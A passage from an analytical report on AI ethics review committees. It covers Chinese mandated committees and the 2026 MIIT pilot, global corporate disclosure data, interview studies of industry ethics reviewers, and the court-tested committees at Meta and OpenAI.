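Xia and colleagues do not report how many projects the committees changed or refused, so for most of the institutions the survey shows only that a committee existed. The researchers also visited some institutions, where people complained of a shortage of qualified reviewers, inconsistent standards, opaque procedures, gaps in following up approved projects and a still incomplete system for holding violators to account. These complaints came from an unstated number of institutions, but they are consistent with the limited penalties in the legal texts.

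Training was more common than committees. Of the 313 institutions, 258 had run some, though more than three in ten firms never had. The training mostly consisted of lectures and reading official documents, with no practice in reviewing a case. Reviewers trained this way may know the principles but not have learned to ask for missing test results, as the stricter boards did in GAO's undercover test.

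### From biomedical firms to AI firms

AI developers might have done better or worse than these firms in 2024. Makers of drugs and medical devices have dealt with ethics committees for decades because they test products on people, and many software firms have no such experience. But a large AI developer has more money and attracts more public attention than a small biotechnology company, so it can more easily staff a committee and has more to gain from announcing one. Xia and colleagues do not give separate figures for AI firms, and any AI firms in their sample had taken part in biomedical projects. China had about 504,000 officially recognised high-technology enterprises, so a sample of 89 could not represent them all even if the survey had covered every field.

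The survey also predates the final AI measures by about 20 months, and some firms have set up committees since. 澎湃新闻's *AI生态公司Soul App成立人工智能伦理与治理委员会，推动负责任的创新* (2026) reports that Soul App, a social networking company, established an AI ethics and governance committee in June 2026. The outlet links the move to AI's growing role in keeping users company and influencing their decisions on social platforms popular with young people.

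The timing suggests that regulation played a part. Soul's announcement came less than three months after the ministries published the AI measures and a few weeks before the rules on AI companions took effect. Those rules also require internal ethics review. A company in this business would have wanted to reassure parents for commercial reasons anyway, so the dates alone don't establish why Soul acted.

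As with Megvii, the public evidence shows only that a committee exists. To tell whether the committee constrains the company, one would need to know when it first sees a new companion feature and whether it has ever made the company give up a feature that kept users on the app.

### The national register

For Chinese officials, the national ethics platform is a better source than announcements. Its user manual (Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China, 2023) describes one procedure for institutions to register their ethics committees and another for them to list activities that need expert re-review. The manual also has a section for supervising departments, so the authorities could count how many AI firms have registered a committee and how many projects those firms have listed for re-review.

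The number of committees would show how far firms comply with the duty to have one. The number of projects on the re-review list would come closer to showing that firms consult their committees, because a committee must examine a project before listing it. Many AI committees with almost no listed projects would suggest either that few firms do high-risk work or that their committees avoid listing projects.

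The register would still miss most of the ways committees constrain research, because firms register listed projects only after approving them. To find out whether committees change projects, officials would have to compare the original applications with the approved versions, and the committees hold both.

### The 2026 pilot

The industry ministry, MIIT, ran a pilot from 1 June to 30 November 2026 to try to get the new system working. Xinhua reported that the pilot would begin in provincial-level regions that already had national pilot zones for AI. MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026) describes the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions in key industries to review their AI work.

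SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes the pilot's terms. Each province nominated one or two cities and had until 20 May, eleven days after the ministry's notice, to submit a plan. The cities were to help organisations set up committees, build service centres for those without one, and test the review procedures on real AI projects using existing guidelines on ethical risk. Provincial authorities had to organise expert re-review and complete at least three cases during the pilot.

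The three-project minimum gave provinces a reason to use a procedure they might otherwise not have used. If no firm's committee in a province listed a project, the province would have had to find three suitable ones itself. The firms most willing to help would probably be those confident of approval, so these cases are a poor guide to how panels treat projects that the firms themselves have doubts about.

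Three cases are also too few to judge a panel. A panel that disapproves of one project in ten would still approve all of its first three about 73 per cent of the time, so three approvals in one province would be little evidence that its panel never disapproves. If ten provinces had such panels and each completed three cases, the chance of no disapprovals among the 30 would be only about 4 per cent. Pooled national figures could therefore reveal whether panels ever overrule a firm's committee.

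The pilot cases may affect more than the firms involved, because MIIT intended to use them when updating the re-review list. Panels that reviewed only medical robots, for example, would have learned little about whether the list should include general-purpose models.

The ministry planned to track progress monthly, including the number of ethics reviews and expert assessments. On 26 August, halfway through the pilot, it told a press conference that it was organising reviews and services in several cities, the Beijing News (新京报) reported. Cities had to submit summary reports after the pilot, and the most successful regions were to receive public recognition, favourable policies and funding.

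These rewards could distort the results. A city that wants funding has a reason to report many reviews, new committees and busy service centres, even if no project changed as a result. Refusals are harder to present as a success because the pilot was also meant to help the industry grow. The most useful figure in a city's report would be the number of projects whose teams had to change their data, testing or planned use before going ahead, with a description of each change.

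The pilot also aimed to produce more than five standards, a database of cases and a certification scheme for companies' management of AI ethics. Standards could provide the concrete measures that people inside the Chinese system say are missing. At the founding of the China Society for Science and Technology Ethics in late November 2026, the scholar Jiang Xiaojuan argued that the field lacks action rather than consensus, according to Science and Technology Daily (科技日报). She said ethical demands come with principles but no concrete ways to measure whether anyone has met them. *China Unveils First Trial AI Ethics Guidelines* (Zhu, 2026) reported that Wei Yiming, who chairs the expert committee on ethics for the industrial and information technology sector, had called in April for measurable technical indicators.

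Measurable standards would also help outsiders judge a committee. If a standard set a maximum error rate for a face recognition system, an expert panel could retest the system and see whether the firm's committee had been lenient. A certificate for a company's management system would be weaker evidence, because a committee that approves everything could still have the charter, trained members and complete minutes that a certifier can confirm.

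### How many services may avoid re-review

Expert panels may never review most of the AI services that the Chinese public uses, because the AI measures exempt certain services that already file with the internet regulator. Official filing figures indicate how large this group could be. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) reports that 748 generative AI services had completed national filing by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year. Local regulators had registered another 435 applications or functions that use an already filed model through a programming interface or similar means, most of them in 2025.

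How many services the exemption frees from needing an outside panel depends on the disputed reading of Article 26. If filing and registration both qualify, the exemption could have covered up to 1,183 services and functions at that point. If only national filing qualifies, it could have covered at most 748. If the exemption requires a regulator willing to reject a service on ethical grounds, and the filing process does not meet that condition, it would have covered none.

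If filings continued at the 2025 rate, the national total would have passed 1,100 by December 2026. These figures count services rather than companies, and one company may file several. They also leave out recommendation algorithms, which firms file separately and which may qualify for the exemption too.

Most of these services would be candidates for expert re-review without the exemption, because the test for filing is so close to the public-opinion item on the re-review list. Ten provinces that each met the pilot's minimum would have completed only 30 re-reviews in six months. The panels would need far more capacity to handle the extra cases, which helps explain why the ministries wanted the exemption.

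Filing totals are weak evidence about ethics committees, even if each filing includes proof of ethics review. The totals count only services whose filings were accepted, and they do not show how many committees read the proposal before training rather than signing a form shortly before launch.

### What companies around the world disclose

Few companies elsewhere report having an AI ethics committee. The Thomson Reuters Foundation, a charity, and UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, collected data on 2,972 companies in 11 sectors for *Responsible AI in practice* (2026). They found that 3.8 per cent of companies claim to have such a committee, which would be about 113 of the whole sample, and 2.5 per cent claim to have an AI safety and security taskforce.

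Broader forms of oversight are much more common. Forty per cent of the companies report that their board or one of its committees oversees AI, and 31 per cent report a team or other resource for governing it. Companies often give this job to the data protection officer they already had for privacy law. A board can ask about AI once a year without seeing any individual project, so these figures are weaker evidence about project review than the 3.8 per cent figure.

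| What companies report | Share of the 2,972 |
|---|---|
| Board or committee oversight of AI | 40% |
| Any impact assessment for AI | 28% |
| Data protection impact assessment | 18% |
| A policy that a human oversees AI systems | 12.4% |
| Human rights impact assessment | 7% |
| An AI ethics committee | 3.8% |
| A formal register of AI models | 2.7% |

Impact assessments are the closest thing in the data to a review of particular projects. At least one kind, most often on data protection or privacy, is reported by 836 companies. An assessment can identify a risk without giving anyone the power to act on it. Only 28.7 per cent of the 836 companies also report a policy on human oversight, and the rest either have no such policy or do not disclose one.

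The lack of model registers makes claims about oversight harder to believe. A company that keeps no list of its AI models cannot easily know whether its committee has seen all of them, and a team could leave a model out without anyone noticing. But some companies may keep a list and see no reason to disclose it.

The researchers used a language model to search annual reports, policies and company websites for answers to a standard set of questions. Staff checked at least 10 per cent of the sample, and companies could correct or add to their entries. The researchers recorded an answer only where a document stated it clearly, and treated anything ambiguous as insufficient information. This guards against giving companies credit for vague promises, but a company anywhere in the dataset with no recorded committee may have one that it did not clearly disclose.

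Among companies worth $50 billion or more, 16.4 per cent report independent AI ethics resources, compared with 6 per cent of the smallest. Large companies can afford more specialists, but part of the gap may reflect disclosure, because they also publish longer reports for investors. The researchers deliberately favoured large companies within each sector, which probably makes the overall figures higher than they would be for companies in general.

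The sample includes energy, property and materials companies, many of which buy AI systems from others. Those buyers decide how to use a model but not how to train it, so a low share of committees among them is less worrying than it would be among developers. The Chinese survey covers organisations that do research, but mostly in biomedicine. Comparing 3.8 per cent with 19 per cent is therefore not a reliable way to judge whether China's mandate works.

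Only 13 per cent of the companies say they follow a formal AI governance framework, and 53 per cent of these name the European Union's AI Act, even though nearly half operate outside the EU. Far fewer name voluntary alternatives; 12 per cent cite the risk framework of the US standards institute NIST. Thomson Reuters Foundation and UNESCO infer that companies are much more likely to follow a framework when the law binds them. That is plausible, but naming a law in an annual report is easy. The Chinese firms in the 2024 survey operated under a binding ethics regime, yet three-quarters of those with a committee had not appointed enough members.

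### Ethics governance and innovation in Chinese cities

*Analysis of the Mechanism of Ethical Governance of Science and Technology* (Yang, Wang and Zhang, 2025) compared the strength of ethics governance in Chinese cities with their scientific and technological innovation from 2019 to 2023. It found that stronger governance had a significant positive effect on innovation, part of which appeared to work through a better legal environment. This is indirect evidence on whether mandated review slows research, as its opponents worry it will.

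The study's fixed effects model in effect compares each city with itself over time, which removes the influence of things that stay the same, such as Shenzhen being richer than most other cities throughout the period. It does not by itself remove the influence of things that change within a city. If a local government opens a technology park, hires more officials and issues ethics guidelines in the same two years, innovation and ethics governance will rise together even if the guidelines have no effect.

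Cause and effect could also run the other way, because a city whose AI industry is growing fast has more reason to write rules for it. The result about the legal environment has the same weakness, since a city may improve its courts and patent protection for reasons unrelated to ethics, and these improvements could encourage innovation directly.

The study is weak evidence against the fear that ethics governance holds innovation back, since a severe effect would probably have shown up in these cities. But the data end in 2023, and the national procedure for ethics review took effect only in December of that year. Firms had hardly begun to use the committees it requires, so the study provides almost no evidence of how much those committees hold innovation back.

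The city-level result is even weaker evidence of constraint, because a city is too large a unit. Suppose a city's firms start 1,000 projects in one year and 1,080 the next, while their new committees stop ten dangerous ones. Innovation has risen even though the committees have constrained research. If the committees had approved everything, the firms would have started 1,090 projects in the second year. A researcher with only the city's totals would see growth in both cases and could not tell whether the committees had stopped any projects.

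## What people who work in these systems report

Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, most based on interviews, of people who build or review AI in companies. In the studies that focus most on ethics staff, the interviewees usually advised product teams and had no power to refuse a project. Their accounts therefore describe internal review offices better than China's mandated committees.

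### The first studies

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed "ethics owners", their term for people in Silicon Valley whose companies had made them responsible for ethics, often across several divisions. They found that this work conflicted with the industry's older belief in merit, technical solutions and the market, and risked being absorbed by it. According to Deng and colleagues, some companies in the study told staff to "respond to, and ideally avoid, public calamities" instead of looking for harmful biases. A reviewer with those instructions has little reason to object to a harm that the press is unlikely to notice.

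For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Of the 26, 21 were in the United States, and 11 did their ethics work as volunteers on top of their official jobs. Most said that their organisations acted only under outside pressure, especially from the press, and some used that pressure in meetings by asking what would happen if ProPublica found out. In several cases, management created a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to launch.

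The researchers then presented their early findings at a workshop, where 13 small groups discussed how to reform an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted committees and individual employees to have a veto that nobody could overrule. But the participants had chosen to attend because they cared about the subject, so their support is weak evidence of how many firms would accept a veto.

Engineers face similar limits. Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *It's about power*, surveyed 115 software engineers and interviewed 21 across five continents. Even relatively powerful engineers often could not resolve their ethical concerns, partly because of their insecure personal circumstances and their employers' incentives. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023), based on interviews with 40 developers, found that they did have some authority to intervene in their own systems for ethical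 reasons, but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. Both findings can be true if developers control the details of a system but not whether the firm builds it.

Two later studies provide most of the detail about how review works. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* is based on interviews with 25 people, mainly current or former ethics workers at technology and consulting firms, and on about 40 hours of observing talks, conferences and webinars. *Minimum Viable Ethics* is based on interviews with 26 people who had worked on AI ethics at eight US technology companies, three of them social media firms. These interviews took place between February and July 2023, when companies were rushing to add generative AI to their products.

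### Late reviews and small concessions

Interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described good experiences with projects they joined at the idea stage, because their suggestions could still shape the product. More often, teams consulted them after training a model and shortly before launching it. One reviewer wondered why teams came so late, and thought most of the resulting anger would disappear if they came earlier.

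Product managers control the schedule and have little to gain from an early review. Some companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics* did not tell their ethics staff the release dates. An applied scientist who joined a major project three months before launch was told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think." The scientist's company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, but these did not guarantee that anyone would act on the results of a review.

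Late review also affects what reviewers ask for. One interviewee, knowing that product teams nearly always left ethics until the end, concentrated on fixes that were still possible then instead of recommending new training data. Another expected teams to choose a "band-aid" nine times out of ten if ethics staff were not involved. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of new products, and the list broke other systems. Teams may therefore accept most recommendations only because reviewers have learned to ask for little.

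Ethics staff also struggle to justify their work by the measures companies use to judge success. A product team can estimate how much a feature will add to revenue or user numbers, while the harm it might cause is uncertain and may fall on people outside the company. An intern at a company that depended on user engagement had to look for proof that leaving its platform alone would lose more money than slowing it down, but he never saw evidence that strong. When another ethics worker recommended tools for testing fairness, engineers asked whether the target was 80 or 85 per cent, and often neither the law nor the company had set one.

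Reviewers therefore bargain. One ethics team wanted to restrict sensitive inputs and outputs in a generative AI product because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it considered this functionality an important selling point. After some argument, it accepted stricter limits elsewhere in the system instead, so the review probably still changed the terms of the release.

Some interviewees avoid arguing about ethics by presenting ethical problems as product defects. One said she rarely used the words "fairness" or "ethics" with product teams and instead offered to help them make something better. This works when a fairer system also pleases customers, but is less useful when the harm falls on a small group or the harmful feature is popular.

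### Sponsors, reorganisations and personal risk

Without formal authority, ethics staff need a senior manager's support. Interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* said that sympathetic executives gave them money and staff, and sometimes pushed for safeguards that product leaders opposed. A former engineer in the other study said that sometimes no vice-president would support delaying somebody else's launch. A team that depends on one executive can lose its influence when that person leaves or changes priorities. Several interviewees had been laid off before the study began, and others were laid off after their interviews.

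Reorganisations cause a similar problem on a smaller scale. The intern at the engagement-driven company had three bosses in three months and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ethics workers spend much of their time getting to know product managers and engineers, and a reorganisation can suddenly separate them. If a manager has promised to add a safeguard in the next release but nobody has written it down, the promise may be lost when the manager moves.

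Raising concerns can also damage a reviewer's career. Companies reward staff for meeting launch dates and product targets, and an objection may threaten both. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem and have to blow the whistle without protection. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work and the most exposed to hostility.

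### What gave reviewers leverage

Ethics staff had more influence where review was required before release. At some companies in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, named people had to approve a product at each of several checkpoints. Review was sometimes optional at first, with ethics staff "banging on virtual doors" to persuade teams to take part, until senior management made it compulsory. Teams then expected the review and had to think about possible harms beforehand. This is some evidence that a committee can influence projects before it sees them, although the people who described the effect also ran the reviews.

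A small minority of interviewees in *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* described a system closer to a mandated committee. Product teams had to assess a project's impact at the start, and a committee had to approve any project that counted as a "sensitive use". Interviewees generally liked this arrangement and said it caught problems that staff without training might miss. They did not report how often the committee refused a project.

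Written records also helped. Some companies required teams to submit risk assessments and test results at each release. Ethics staff used these to set conditions, and could insist on the most important changes before launch and schedule others for later versions. Interviewees said senior leaders read the documents closely, asked how teams had chosen their tests and questioned results that looked cherry-picked.

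The law was the most effective argument. One interviewee said that if a single lawyer says regulation requires something, "this will override any amount of executive disgruntlement and disagreement". Deng and colleagues found that even the prospect of regulation led companies to write internal policies and hire specialists. Both findings support the case for a mandate.

But legal leverage mostly covers what the law specifies. Some ethics teams moved staff to compliance and had fewer left to work on explaining AI decisions or giving users more control. A product manager who worked on fairness said there was "virtually no way" to get a change made if it hurt the product and there was no near-term legal risk. Deng and colleagues report that companies in finance, recruitment and health care often formally required fairness testing but rarely provided enough support or people with the skills to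 do it.

Researchers disagree about whether vague laws help or hurt reviewers. Rakova and colleagues cite Bamberger and Mulligan's work on corporate privacy, which found that ambiguity made companies rely on their privacy professionals' judgement, which gave those professionals more power. *Minimum Viable Ethics* draws the opposite lesson from Waldman's research, in which companies used vague privacy rules to define compliance in ways that suited them. The difference may depend on who interprets the rules. A respected reviewer with access to the board can use a vague rule to demand more, while a junior one will probably have to accept the company lawyers' reading. China's vague review criteria could lead to either outcome.

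### Recent studies

More recent research suggests that ethics work has become more professional. Deng and colleagues found that before 2023, fairness testing was usually improvised by a few motivated employees, while later studies describe specialised staff, regular procedures and earlier checks. Some companies now include good documentation in employees' performance targets, which partly addresses the complaint that ethics work earns no credit. In one of the studies they reviewed, Vaast interviewed the same 26 people in 2020 and again in 2023. The interviewees thought their field had come to take AI ethics more seriously.

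The old obstacles remain, however. More than 120 of the 161 studies mention that companies give ethics work lower priority than other AI development. That total combines studies from 2019 to 2025, so it can't show whether the problem has become less common. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, which gives them good access to the industry but also ties them to one of the companies that such research examines.

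Formal review boards receive little attention in this literature. One exception is *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2024), an interview study of how such boards compare with other forms of internal oversight. Drawing partly on this work, Deng and colleagues conclude that the boards are still fairly rare and often lack clear authority, resources or a place in the development process.

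For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), researchers attended three meetings of a technology organisation's AI governance team, eight project meetings and four working sessions in 2023, and interviewed five people. They were there to help the organisation adopt its new review processes, but found that the tools mattered less than resistance from the staff meant to use them. Even if a mandate makes such staff fill in a form, it can't make them describe their project's risks candidly. The study covers one organisation, so others may meet less resistance.

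Some developers, as well as ethics specialists, are uneasy about AI and other software. IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports that more than half of 421 developers surveyed had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company.

There is much less evidence from China. Only nine of the 161 studies included participants from Asia. One of the 161, by Di in 2023, compared Chinese and US practitioners. The Americans worried that big data would reinforce racial and gender inequality, while the Chinese more often expected it to reduce income gaps between regions. If reviewers share this optimism, they may approve projects even without pressure from management. But practitioners' general attitudes are weak evidence of how a committee would judge a particular system.

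Researchers can interview Chinese product staff about sensitive subjects. *Privacy Perspectives and Practices of Chinese Smart Home Product Teams* (2025) draws on interviews in Mandarin about privacy in household devices, not ethics committees. The researchers removed company names and project details from the transcripts. The closest Chinese evidence on committees is still the complaints from the 2024 survey's site visits. Interviews with committee members could reveal whether they see projects before training begins and how they decide what belongs on the re-review list.

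Evidence is also lacking from the companies building the most advanced models. Deng and colleagues note that most studies up to August 2025 did not focus on generative AI, and they call for research inside firms such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. These firms may face more pressure to launch products than the companies in the earlier studies, but they also employ more people whose main job is safety.

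### How far to trust the accounts

Many of the people who know most about these systems can't talk about them. *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* draws on 25 interviews, which required contacting more than 150 people. Many of those who declined cited confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024) draws on interviews with only 12 people, some of whom refused to answer certain questions for the same reason. *Content Moderation Futures* (2025) describes similar restrictions across the technology industry.

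The people who talk to researchers are not typical. *Going public* (2023), a study of public participation in commercial AI labs, acknowledges that many of its interviewees already had an interest in ethical AI. People who have left a company may also speak more freely than those who remain, and may have left because a dispute went badly. This could make failure look more common than it is. But a company with something to hide has more reason to enforce confidentiality agreements, which would keep some of the worst cases out of the research.

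The interviews are also less varied than their number suggests. Half of the 26 participants in *Minimum Viable Ethics* worked at three social media companies, so several may have described the same managers or the same product launch. Readers can't tell, because researchers hide company names to protect participants. *Beyond the principle-practice gap* (2026) also keeps job titles, technologies and locations vague because the field is so small. These precautions are necessary, but they prevent anyone from checking an interviewee's account against a product's release history.

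Reviewers also have reasons to give slanted accounts. Those whose jobs depend on showing results may exaggerate their influence, and those who lost an argument may prefer to believe that nobody listened rather than that their case was weak. One manager, a director at a large technology company, told the interviewer for *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* that he had never needed the fairness team. He said ethical problems rarely arose because the company was well managed, but academics had repeatedly criticised it for racial bias in its algorithms.

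Even candid reviewers may not know whether they changed a decision. Many interviewees in *Minimum Viable Ethics* could describe in detail how they found and measured a problem, but admitted they had little insight into how the product team then decided what to do. Product managers would know more, but few studies focus on them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, researchers wrote to ten product managers they knew at large technology firms. Six replied, and only one of them had heard of an AI ethics team at their company.

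The studies give stronger evidence of how reviews fail than of how often they fail. Over several years, different researchers heard about late consultation, launch pressure and dependence on senior managers at different companies, so it is unlikely that a few unhappy employees invented these problems. But nobody drew a random sample of reviews and followed each one to a decision. Of the 161 studies in the review by Deng and colleagues, only three used contextual inquiry, in which researchers observe and question people as they work, and only two ran controlled experiments.

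## Committees that US authorities have required: Meta's privacy committee and OpenAI's safety committee

Most reviewers in the interview studies could only advise, but US authorities have required Meta and OpenAI to each keep a committee of directors with written powers. Both have since been in court, and the filings and testimony contain evidence that interviewers rarely get.

### The privacy committee that Facebook had to create

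In July 2019 Facebook (renamed Meta in 2021) agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated an earlier privacy order from the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. The settlement took effect in April 2020 and lasts at least 20 years. It requires a review before each launch, a committee of directors and an outside assessor (US District Court for the District of Columbia, *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief*, 2019).

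Before Facebook introduces or changes any product, service or practice that uses personal information, its staff must assess the privacy risks and the safeguards against them. They must record whether the proposal was approved, approved with conditions or rejected. If the risk is material, for instance because the product is for children or uses health data, they must also list the safeguards they decided against and explain why. Training an AI model on users' posts would presumably count as a changed practice, so the order could affect decisions about training as well as launches.

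However, staff only have to describe a reviewed product if the company "ultimately implemented" it. The descriptions can leave out a product that Facebook dropped after a bad review, although it would be the best evidence that the reviews constrain the company. The record of an implemented product can include a rejection, so the order seems to let the company overrule its reviewers.

Meta's Independent Privacy Committee consists of directors who are not executives or employees. It meets at least four times a year, and management must brief it each quarter on privacy risks and compliance. According to the FTC's fact sheet on the settlement, the committee would review "all material privacy issues and decisions". But under the order it only receives briefings and reports. It has no vote on whether a product launches and cannot refuse a project.

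The committee instead has power over personnel. Facebook cannot remove its chief privacy officer for products, or the outside assessor, unless a majority of the committee agrees. The committee's members are also hard to remove. Only a separate group of independent directors can propose appointing or removing them, and removing one from the board for good-faith privacy work takes two-thirds of the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, controlled a majority of the votes but less than two-thirds, so he could not do this alone.

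The outside assessor reports on the whole privacy programme, first after six months and then every two years. Facebook chooses the assessor, but the committee and the FTC must approve the choice. The assessor may not rely mainly on what management asserts, and must give the FTC any document it requests. The assessor also meets the committee each quarter without management, so the directors have a source of information that executives don't control.

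The FTC (2019) majority defended the settlement by describing five overlapping channels of compliance, starting with the committee. It said that if one channel missed a problem, another could catch it, and the company would probably fix it quickly.

### What the assessor found, and how Meta replied

The consultancy Protiviti, which Facebook chose as its assessor, delivered its first report on 1 July 2021. The FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order* quotes the report's conclusion that the foundations of an effective programme were in place but that "substantial additional work is required". The public version blacks out most of the details, including Protiviti's findings on pre-launch reviews. In *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, Protti (2021), the company's chief privacy officer for products, wrote that the agreement had already improved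 virtually every aspect of its approach to privacy, and that the report was only the first step in a long process.

In May 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to set up an effective privacy programme and of misleading users about two products. Some outside apps kept receiving people's data after Meta had promised to cut them off, and coding errors let children on Messenger Kids talk to contacts their parents had not approved.

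The FTC proposed to ban Meta from releasing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed in writing that the privacy programme had no material gaps. The proposal would also have stopped Meta from using data it collected from under-18s to make money or to improve its models and algorithms, even after those users turned 18. This restriction on data would have directly limited Meta's training decisions, which the committee has no stated power to do.

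Meta's *Upholding Our Commitment to Protecting Your Privacy* (2023) called the move a "political stunt" and denied any violation. Meta objected that the FTC was relying on the first six months of a 20-year agreement and had acted just before the assessor was due to report on later work. Its formal response described the app and Messenger Kids problems as technical errors that the company itself had disclosed. In a second, almost entirely redacted filing, Meta (2024) argued that it had addressed all the assessor's 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design.

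Meta is right that the FTC's evidence was old. The Messenger Kids errors ended in July 2019 and the app problem in June 2020, before the August 2020 deadline for creating the committee, so neither is a fair test of it. The outside assessor's findings are more relevant, but they cover a programme that had only just started. The assessor did find gaps and report them to the authorities. The FTC then took 22 months to act publicly, though its majority had predicted that problems would be repaired quickly.

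The redactions also hide whether the reviews changed any products. The order requires Meta to review products before launch, which is the second of the five levels of evidence. The public filings offer little support for a higher level.

Before the FTC ruled on the proposal, Meta asked the US District Court for the District of Columbia, which had approved the settlement, to stop the agency. Meta argued that only the court could change the terms, according to the court's ruling. Judge Timothy Kelly decided that he lacked jurisdiction, but an appeals court reversed him, according to MediaPost's *Court Revives Meta Challenge To Proposed FTC Privacy Restrictions*. MLex's *Meta’s US constitutional challenge to reopening 2020 privacy settlement gets revived* (2025) explains that the appeals court relied on a clause of the settlement.

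The FTC's commissioners concluded in their *Commission Decision Regarding Section 5(b) Modification Authority* that they could modify the order, subject to the court challenge. The government opposed a renewed motion from Meta in April 2026 (MLex's *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt* (2026)). Meta's lawyer was still arguing the point at a hearing in November, according to Law360's *Meta Says DC Fed. Court Has Oversight Of FTC Settlement*.

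Three and a half years after the FTC proposed its ban on launches, the parties were still arguing about who could change the order. In October 2026, in a separate case, a New Mexico state judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion for lying to the public about data privacy (Law360's *Meta Owes $25B After NM Data Privacy Trial*). That case was not about how Meta's privacy committee worked.

### How OpenAI's committee became a mandated one

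OpenAI's board created its Safety and Security Committee in May 2024 and included the chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. Altman left the committee that September, and Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. A board resolution of 15 September 2024 set out the committee's powers. The committee was voluntary at that point because the board could have weakened or abolished it.

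The committee became mandatory because OpenAI wanted to restructure. The company began as a nonprofit, and in 2024 it planned to end the nonprofit's control of its business. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, could have challenged the plan. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) recounts that OpenAI dropped its original proposal after both offices intervened. The nonprofit instead kept control of a new public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

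The two states obtained commitments in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, contains the fuller text. The committee must stay with the nonprofit, and it can require the company to reduce a risk, "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even if a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds.

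Under the memorandum, a contract will also give the committee an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security. The committee oversees both the development and the deployment of models. The memorandum explicitly lets it halt releases, but doesn't mention halting other work or define a safety or security action. The committee's power to stop a training run, or a model that only employees use, therefore depends on the contract, which OpenAI has not published.

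The company's directors also have a duty to consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety and security matters. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches or exceeds people at most work) benefits all of humanity. This duty would be hard to enforce, because a director who wants an early launch for the money can say that humanity needs the product soon.

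### How independent OpenAI's committee is

OpenAI's safety committee draws its members from the nonprofit's board. The committee's chair cannot sit on the company's board but can attend all of that board's meetings and receives the same information as its directors. The committee had four members when O'Brien (2025) described it for the Associated Press in *The professor leading OpenAI's safety panel*, and the three besides the chair also sat on the company's board.

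The main weakness is that the nonprofit can appoint and remove the company's directors, but the two boards have nearly all the same members. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by a group of advocates who had opposed the original plan, points out that shareholders can also remove company directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in any 12 months. Shareholders cannot use that vote against Kolter, the committee's chair, because he isn't on the company's board, so he is better protected than the other three members.

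The nonprofit also has a financial interest in the company's growth. It received shares worth about $130 billion in the restructuring and will get more if the share price rises at least tenfold within 15 years. Not For Private Gain warns that this could bias the committee towards speed. The committee's members don't receive that money, so the incentive is weaker than a bonus would be.

The attorneys general have several ways to enforce the agreement. OpenAI must give California advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority. Senior company staff must be available to meet California officials every quarter, and members of one of the nonprofit board's committees must be available twice a year. Either side can take a dispute to a court in San Francisco, and OpenAI cannot end the agreement without California's consent. Because the attorneys general supervise charities, Not For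 Private Gain thinks they could also intervene if the committee let OpenAI release a dangerous model for commercial reasons.

But the memorandum sets no fines, and OpenAI does not have to report the committee's individual decisions to the state. The attorneys general had the most leverage before the restructuring, when they could still have tried to block it.

| | AI committee in a Chinese firm | Meta's privacy committee | OpenAI's safety committee |
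|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members | The firm | Independent directors | The nonprofit's board |
| Can it refuse a launch? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Protection from removal | None specified | Two-thirds shareholder vote | None specified |
| Regular outside check | Expert panel, for listed projects only | Assessor, every two years | None in the agreement |
| Who can enforce the rules | Ministries and provinces | FTC and Justice Department | Two attorneys general |

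Neither American committee has both the protection from removal that Meta's members enjoy and the power over releases that OpenAI's members hold.

### Two delays, described under oath

Kolter told O'Brien in 2025 that the committee could ask OpenAI to delay a release until it had dealt with a risk. He declined to say whether the committee had ever halted or changed a release, because its proceedings were confidential.

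Kolter testified in May 2026 in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, over the company's move away from its nonprofit origins. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he said the committee had formally requested a delay twice. It had also asked for more information on many other occasions, which held up the model concerned. He said nobody had pushed back. The jury rejected Musk's claims later that month (Tabios (2026), in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

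Kolter's testimony is the clearest public evidence that a mandated committee has delayed an AI model, which is the fourth of the five levels. He gave a specific number under oath. But he did not say when the delays took place, so they may have happened before the October 2025 agreement, while the committee was still voluntary. It is also unclear which models he meant, how long the delays lasted and whether OpenAI's own staff already wanted more time.

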